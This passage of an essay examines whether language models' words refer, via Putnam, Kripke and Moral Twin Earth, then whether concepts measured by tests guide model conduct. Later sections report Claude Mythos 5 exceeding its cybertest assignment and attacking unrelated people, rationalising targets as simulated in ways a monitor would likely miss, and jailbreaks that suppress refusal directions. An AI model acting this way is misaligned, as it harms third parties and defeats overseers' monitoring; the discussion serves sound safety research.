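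A stronger argument is that models learn only to predict tokens, the pieces of text they process. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as English texts, training on them would produce the same model. They conclude that the model isn't sensitive to meaning. An externalist can reply that the two Oscars are also identical inside and still refer to different liquids. This shows that identical insides are compatible with different reference, but not that the model has the tendency to conform that Kripke's condition requires.

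Researchers could test for that tendency by seeing how a model responds to correction. A zoologist could correct the model about an animal it misclassifies, and in a separate conversation someone with no relevant knowledge could give it a false correction. A system that conforms to expert usage should accept the zoologist's correction more readily, treat its earlier answer as a mistake and apply the correction to similar animals. A system that accepts both corrections may just tend to agree with users. Passing this test wouldn't satisfy Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who also require the right kind of internal cause, but people credit children with such intentions on much the same evidence.

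### Reference without intention

Some philosophers think a system can refer to something without intending to. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Cappelen and Dever hold that it can refer to the main causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, and that if a famous boxer were the main source of what a model had learned about the name, a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. Such a theory has to take into account the conversation as well as the training text.

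Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer a simpler account of reference, at least for printed words. If a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. The copier has no intentions, and the reference comes from the biographer, so Lederman and Mahowald call it derivative.

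Language models also write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these can be derivatively meaningful if the model reliably produces intelligible text when given intelligible text. A program that drew single words at random from the biography would fail this condition. If it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word might still refer, but the sentence as a whole would mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond to statistical patterns that go along with intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself. This objection is more of a problem for whole sentences than for individual words, which need only an appropriate link to earlier uses.

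### Which words, and who does the referring?

Most words are neither names, like "Peano", nor terms for natural substances, like "water". Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept that Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is valid for those narrow classes but ask what "democracy" or "love" would trace back to. They think such words lead back to concepts that organize people's experience and knowledge, not to things in the world. "Here" and "now" raise a different problem, because their reference depends on where and when the speaker is, and it is unclear where a language model is.

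This matters for AI because people often give systems goals that depend on words like "health", "harm" and "fair". Nobody fixed the reference of "health" by pointing to a sample, as people may have done for gold. Doctors know more than most people about health, so some division of linguistic labor probably applies. But a doctor can't settle whether an elderly person with well-controlled diabetes counts as healthy in the way a botanist can settle whether a tree is an elm, because the question is partly about how to use the word.

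Baggio and Murphy also object more generally as *internalists*, who explain meaning through the speaker's mind. They hold that people, rather than words, refer to things. On their view, Luke's text and the ants' trail give a reader the same kind of data, but differ in what the reader takes the writer to have intended. They argue that a model lacks such intentions and the mental structures behind them, so neither the model nor its words refer.

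If words never refer, however, a model's words are no different in this respect from the words in a book. Baggio and Murphy also see a problem with saying that a model's text has no connection to its subject. If "Peano" in a biography written by a chatbot had nothing to do with Peano, readers couldn't call anything in the biography true or false. Baggio and Murphy suggest that the text can be *about* Peano, or about electrons, without the model referring to them. That is enough for scoring factual answers, so researchers can accept this view and keep using most of their tests.

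### Does reference need contact with the world?

Bender and Koller hold that a system trained only on text can't learn what speakers intend to refer to, because it has no perceptual contact with those things. The standard reply is that people refer to Shakespeare without having met him, because the name reached them through a chain of speakers, at least one of whom must have met him.

Mandelkern and Linzen add the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to exchange messages through a screen connected to his brain. They expect most people to agree that Izzy can write about Peano. The example shows that sensory contact isn't obviously necessary. But Izzy is human, and people may readily believe that he refers to Peano because they assume he has ordinary human intentions.

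Models that process images are less isolated from the world. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that their access to it is still indirect, because it goes through representations shaped by a task. Human vision is also indirect in some sense, so indirectness alone can't rule out reference. A sensory gap in a model's ratings doesn't show that its words fail to refer either, just as Putnam's ignorance of trees didn't show that his words for them failed to refer.

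Lederman and Mahowald describe a different proposal, by Coelho Mollo and Millière, that reference requires a standard of correctness connecting a model's words to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training on human feedback usually provides this standard, because the people giving feedback reward true answers. Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful.

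Researchers were divided on the broader question of whether models can understand language before chatbots were widely used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense.

### Names that a model invents

A newly invented name has no history of use that could settle what it refers to. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was active in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it is very unlikely that anyone in the training text had called him that. Lederman and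 Mahowald also propose a harder version in which the model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, so that neither the names nor the things named existed before.

If these names refer, where does the reference come from? Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might supply it:

| Source of the intention | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who give feedback in training | Models without such training could probably do the task too |
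| The model's creators | A team might have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
| The person who writes the prompt | A random program might have produced the same prompt |
| The reader | A reader can also find meaning in marks that the wind left in sand |

They consider the reader's intentions the most promising of these, but think it may be simpler to say that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behavior well. For anyone who finds that theory at all plausible, invented names are evidence that models have intentions.

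The Starlight example is weaker than it looks because much of the description also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and went to the guillotine on the same day. The model may never have settled on one man. A researcher could stop the conversation after the description, generate a hundred separate continuations from that point, and ask in each one who Starlight is. If the answer were always Robespierre, the hypothesis that the model intended him would help explain the answers. If the answers were divided between the two men, the name might have no definite reference.

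### The printed word and the representation behind it

Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words a model produces refer to anything, and set aside whether the model itself does. Lederman and Mahowald likewise separate what an agent refers to from what a piece of writing refers to. An answer about a model's words doesn't settle what its internal representations refer to, if anything.

Suppose a city asks Putnam to cut down its diseased elms. "Elms" refers to elms in the order, and also when he repeats the order back. But if he goes by his own concept, he will cut down beeches too, even though his word has the right reference. In practice, he can avoid this mistake because he knows he can't tell the two trees apart and can ask someone.

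A model's word "health" could have inherited its ordinary reference from human use while the activation pattern that guides the model's choices responds to the absence of a recorded diagnosis. The model's goals would use that pattern rather than the word. People have never used the pattern as a word, so it has no experts or history of communication to settle what it refers to.

An externalist might extend the argument from words to the patterns inside a model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a person can acquire a concept of Peano just by reading about him on a web page, so the externalist might say that a pattern formed during training on text about health is about health. They reply that a vector doesn't represent something just because that thing is its main cause, since most effects don't represent anything. Even if the externalist is right, we couldn't tell from the pattern's origin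 which plans it will favor.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes Pavlick's view that researchers should study the representations directly instead of relying on thought experiments. For "health", they could compare activations on cases where a person's health and medical record don't match. A readout trained only on ordinary cases, where "healthy" and "no diagnosis on record" have the same labels, could learn either concept, so its answers on the mismatched cases would be weak evidence of which one the model uses. Researchers would also need to change the activations and see whether the model's choices change.

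### Moral words and Moral Twin Earth

Some moral realists treat "good" and "right" much like "water". Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, attribute this approach to David Brink, Richard Boyd and Peter Railton. In a simple version, "right" refers to whatever natural property of actions causally regulates how people use the word. If that property is maximizing happiness, then "right" refers to maximizing happiness, even if nobody has realized it.

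Horgan and Timmons object with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, which the blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains. The inhabitants use "right" and "wrong" to praise, blame and decide what to do, as we do, but their use is regulated by a different property from ours, such as whether an action respects certain duties. A visitor from Earth says it is right to break a promise to make more people happy, and a local says it is wrong. If "right" worked like "water", both could be correct, because they would be talking about different properties and wouldn't really disagree. Yet it seems natural to say, as Levy's *Moore on Twin Earth* puts the intuition, that they disagree about morality. Horgan and Timmons conclude that a causal theory of "water" doesn't carry over to "right".

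According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, the two standard realist replies are to explain away the intuition or to develop a different account of moral language that avoids the problem. Jorn Sonderholm took the first approach, arguing that the intuitions are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended the intuitions in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. In *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, Geirsson (2005) thinks Horgan and Timmons's argument fails but rejects this form of realism for other reasons. The intuition seems strong enough that anyone who applies a causal theory to a model's moral words should at least explain it.

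Both sides of this dispute allow that speakers can refer to the same thing and still reach different verdicts. If Horgan and Timmons are right, people on the two planets are discussing the same subject, though they disagree about many cases. On the causal theory, people within one community can also be badly mistaken about right and wrong, just as people once were about the nature of water. A model that disagrees with most people about a third of all dilemmas may therefore still be referring to the same thing as they are when it calls an act wrong.

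Agreement in verdicts isn't enough to show that two speakers refer to the same property either. Most theft and cruelty both fails to maximize happiness and violates a duty, so on the causal theory two speakers could agree on every ordinary item while referring to different properties. If reference instead depends on the role a word plays in praise, blame and choice, someone can still give matching verdicts without using the word in that way. An anthropologist, for example, may learn to predict exactly which acts a community calls "taboo" without condemning any of them.

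The causal theory is especially hard to apply to models because two histories shape their use of "wrong". The original training text connects the word with whatever regulates human usage, but later training may tie it to the raters' disapproval, the rival concept described earlier. If the raters' disapproval now regulates the model's use of "wrong", the word may refer to that disapproval. Human feedback could then change the word's reference, although Coelho Mollo and Millière see such feedback as a way to secure reference. The reference of "water" is less likely to change, because raters have no reason to reward calling some other liquid water.

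A theory based on the word's role avoids this choice between histories, but it requires the model both to judge correctly which actions are "wrong" and to treat that judgment as a reason against an action when choosing what to do.

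## Whether the concept a test measures also guides the model's actions

Suppose a hospital tests a model by asking which of a thousand patients are healthy, and the model answers correctly. The hospital then lets it decide whom to call in for check-ups. This is a practical example of the pointers problem, because the test showed how the model answers questions about health but not what criteria it uses to choose patients.

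A model's actions may not match its answers for several reasons. A question about health brings up the concept, but nobody mentions it in the middle of a long scheduling task. Models match people much better when they rate supplied properties than when they list their own, and a model may likewise recognize harm when asked but never raise it unprompted. It may also apply the right concept to the wrong facts, for instance if it has concluded that the patient records are a training exercise. It may identify a patient as ill but give more weight to finishing the list. Or it may schedule using a different concept, such as "no diagnosis on record".

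Training may widen the gap. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that training in good conduct may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, and couldn't check this because they lacked the necessary details of the model's training.

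### Comparing verdicts with conduct

The basic check is to ask the model for a verdict, such as whether an action is harmful, give it a task in which that verdict should affect what it does, and compare its behavior with the verdict. The question and the task should be in separate conversations, because asking about harm first may make the model more careful, and asking afterwards may lead it to defend what it did.

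The choice of cases matters as much here as in a questionnaire. Here are invented results for the scheduling model, covering two kinds of ordinary patient and two kinds whose health and records don't match.

| Patient | Model says the patient is ill | Model calls the patient in |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with a diagnosis on record | 98% | 97% |
| Healthy, with no diagnosis | 3% | 4% |
| Ill, with symptoms in the nurse's notes but no diagnosis | 94% | 11% |
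| Healthy, with a diagnosis entered by mistake | 8% | 90% |

If only 4% of patients belong to the last two rows, the model's verdicts and actions can still match for about 96% of patients. Yet those rows show fairly clearly that the model relies on health when it answers questions and on diagnosis when it schedules.

Before concluding that, the researcher should rule out other explanations. The model may never have opened the nurse's notes during the task, which a log of its actions would show. Its instructions may have been to call in only patients with a diagnosis. People doing the same job in a hurry might also go by the diagnosis, so the test needs human participants who both give verdicts and do the task. Otherwise, a researcher may attribute to the model alone an inconsistency that people share.

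Changing one fact at a time also helps. If adding symptoms to a patient's notes makes the model more likely both to say that the patient is ill and to call the patient in, the verdict and the action at least respond to the same evidence. This is more informative than a high overall rate of agreement, which may come entirely from easy cases.

### Who gets the kidney

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compares models' moral judgments with decisions that might depend on them. It tests 12 models, seven of them with extended reasoning both on and off, on stories adapted from earlier studies of people. In the main set of stories, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behavior, while Patient B has, for example, smoked or drunk heavily. The model judges how responsible Patient B is and decides whether the kidney should go to A, to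 B or to one of them at random.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is B responsible for the behavior? (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Is it unfair to decide by B's behavior? (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Share giving the kidney to A | 67.6% | 9.4% with reasoning, 24.7% without |

Most models nearly always chose at random, but Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to A almost every time, and GPT-5.4-mini gave it to B in about a fifth of trials, compared with 3.2% for people.

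The middle row shows that the models judge it unfair to decide by past behavior, and they don't decide by it. The first and last rows alone would suggest that the models don't act on their judgments. Some models rated B highly responsible but still chose at random. In most of their written reasoning, they acknowledged B's responsibility and then set it aside in favor of equal treatment. The models and the people seem to agree about who is responsible but disagree about how that should affect the choice.

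The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of its results. It calls the models "internally consistent" and separates its finding from a *value–action gap*, in which a model states one preference and then chooses against it. Later it describes a deficit in turning moral knowledge into action. The first description fits the results better. Test designers should therefore ask for the verdict that bears most directly on the decision, since a person can reasonably answer yes to "Is he responsible?" and no to "Should he lose his place?"

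Hosseini and colleagues also varied whether Patient B could have known the risks, which tests consistency between judgment and choice better than the averages do. When B had no access to the information, the models rated B as much less responsible. Models without extended reasoning also favored A less, with A's share of the kidneys falling from 37.4% to 12.6%, so their choices moved in the same direction as their judgments. People's ratings hardly changed, so the models were consistent on this point but differed from most people.

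However, the "decision" here was just another questionnaire answer. The models had no waiting list to manage and no other task to complete. The result held when the researchers asked about the allocation on its own, so the earlier questions didn't produce it, but it is still weak evidence of how a model would behave with real control over transplants. The earlier work on value–action gaps that the paper cites, including a 2025 study by Shen, Clark and Mitra, also relies on choices in described scenarios. A model that does badly on such a test already has a problem, but one that does well may still act differently in a long task.

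### Saying that an attack would do harm, and attacking

The clearest evidence of a gap between the concept a test measures and a model's actions comes from how models behave in long tasks. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of its assignment in nine of 43 runs of a UK AISI cybersecurity skills test, in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the model tried to attack people unconnected to the test.

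Järviniemi and colleagues then studied the behavior in simulations. The more evidence Mythos 5 had that its target was a real, unrelated person, the more often it said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm someone and was outside its task, but its attack rate did not change. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm.

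Mythos 5 attacked in only three of 25 runs when it was explicitly told not to, so the instruction did change its behavior. It responded far more to the ban than to the fact that a person would get hurt. This is roughly what one would expect if "forbidden" influenced its actions more than "harmful" did, although that is a lot to infer from 25 runs in one kind of task.

Depending on the model, the models explicitly considered real-world harm in their written reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack. In the rest, the concept they had applied so well when questioned apparently never came up. When they did consider harm, they often then said that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments for this than any other model, and every argument that the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the target wasn't real.

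Anthropic found two similar problems when it investigated other incidents involving its models. It calls one "biased reasoning", a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that the model was on the real internet. The other is "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Asking a model more questions about what counts as harm would not help with either problem. A model with biased reasoning may have a good concept of harm but apply it to a convenient version of the facts, and a reckless model may get both the concept and the facts right and still go ahead.

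The apparent size of the gap also depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, without mentioning harm, they saw clear evidence of a mismatch in three models instead of six. Including the word "harm" in the question may prompt a model to consider harm when it otherwise would not.

Good conduct can mislead in the same way as good answers. In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted an attack in 60% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. But GPT-5.5's written reasoning showed that it stopped short mainly because an attack would be hard to carry out, not because it would be wrong, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in either set of experiments, and it usually reasoned that attacking was harmful or outside the task. It is the best example of consistency in the study, though its reasoning also showed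 more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, and the researchers can't say how it would act without that suspicion.

### Changing the representation

Comparing a model's answers with its actions shows whether they differ, but not which representation produced either. Researchers investigate this with an *intervention test*, in which they change something inside the model while it runs.

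For the scheduling model, a researcher would start with pairs of cases that differ in the patient's health but have identical diagnoses on record, which keeps the two concepts apart. Subtracting the average activations for healthy patients from those for ill ones gives a vector, v, that should represent illness. The researcher then adds some multiple of v to the activations, h, in one layer as the model runs:

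h′ = h + αv.

A positive α should make a patient seem more ill to the model, and a negative one less ill. To remove the concept instead, the researcher scales v to length 1, calls the result u, and subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u.

The model then answers questions and does its task with the altered activations.

| Verdict | Conduct | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
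| Changes | Changes | One representation affects both |
| Changes | Stays the same | The task runs on something else |
| Stays the same | Changes | The vector affects action without affecting the judgment |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The vector is wrong or too weak, or the model has another route |

The first row is easy to misread because a large enough disturbance will change almost anything a model does. Researchers should compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same length and check that the model can still do unrelated work. Even a result that passes both checks shows only that the representation affects both the model's test answers and its actions. The representation may still be of a rival concept, so researchers also have to include the mismatched patients here.

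In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found one direction in the activations of open models that tracks whether a request is harmful, and a different one that tracks whether the model will refuse it. Pushing the activations along the first direction made the models interpret harmless requests as harmful. Pushing them along the second tended to make the models refuse without reversing their judgment of whether the request was harmful. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

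In those models, then, recognizing harm and refusing to take part in it depend on partly separate mechanisms, and someone can disable the refusal without affecting the recognition. A questionnaire about harm would give the same score before and after. But refusing a request is a single step at the start of a conversation, so this result may not apply to hours of independent work.

The UK experiments changed what the model was told, not its internal representations, so they don't show why Mythos 5 continued its attacks. A researcher with access to its activations could strengthen the direction for harm partway through the task. If the attacks stopped, the concept could guide the model's actions but had been too weak or inactive to do so before. If the model began to describe its plan as harmful but continued anyway, its actions would seem to depend on something else.

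### What good moral answers show

An older dispute involves the same distinction. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 should have made Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger more optimistic. All three were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

The argument concerns what MIRI called *value identification*, which Barnett takes to mean producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as people would. MIRI's writers had stressed that this was hard because human values are complicated. In a well-known essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to get farther from the center of a burning building. The wish leaves out nearly everything the person cares about, such as whether she arrives unharmed. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 can correctly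 infer what the person wants. When asked whether an outcome is good or bad, it gives an answer close to an average person's, so something like the required function was already available.

Barnett argued that GPT-4 outputs its judgments where people can use them, whereas a system that merely understands people's values might lie about them or keep quiet. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI never to understand them.

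Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting that content into the system's preferences, and that the complexity of human values matters because it makes the content so large. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful if anyone could build the machine but don't solve the problem of building it. Soares had said that most of the difficulty was in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", rather than in choosing the target. Bensinger asked what Barnett's function added, since an AI system could already consult a human.

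Other readers answered Bensinger's question fairly well. A person on the phone is slow and lacks context, but a language model can follow every step of another system's work, or even be the part of that system that does the thinking. A different objection, which is harder to answer, is that as models learn more about the world, it becomes easier to point to human values inside them, but also to everything else. The outcome depends on whether training selects the intended concept over its rivals. A model that understands hospitals better will have clearer concepts of both health and "no diagnosis on record", but that improvement doesn't by itself make training favor either one.

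The two sides also look for different evidence. Barnett offered to bet that AI systems would soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do, and predicted that they wouldn't fail dramatically at simple chores by taking instructions too literally. A year later, Barnett restated the claim as one about behavior, saying that language models usually do what their users mean. Frequent failures to do what users mean would therefore count against this view, even if the models scored well on questionnaires.

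Yudkowsky sees little hope in correct answers to questions about values. In a later reply he allowed that language models might be slightly good news, because readable sentences might become essential to how a system thinks, but he considered the opacity of deep learning a much larger piece of bad news. Vojta Kovarik, who broadly shares MIRI's view, accepts that current models do care about people's preferences. Kovarik asks whether powerful models will do so robustly, without also caring about other things and without that care breaking down under strong optimization. One result that would change Kovarik's mind is a model that nobody can jailbreak, even without separate filters on its inputs and outputs.

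Some of the skeptics' claims need a clearer test, such as the claim that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. One commenter asked how anyone knows this and what observation would show the difference. Intervention tests are a reasonable place to start, because they can show whether a system's representation of harm affects what it does.

The UK findings support MIRI's side on the main point, because Mythos 5 attacked even though it could say that an attack would harm a real person. But the findings also suggest a use for the kind of function Barnett described. Since the model often gave the right verdict when asked separately, a developer could ask a second copy whether each risky step is harmful before the model takes it, and block the step if the copy says yes.

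That safeguard would work only if the second copy judged the facts independently. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. The longer Mythos 5 worked on the task, the more likely it became to say that its target was simulated, even when asked directly. A copy that sees only the planned action and the evidence about the target might do better than one that also reads the first copy's justifications.
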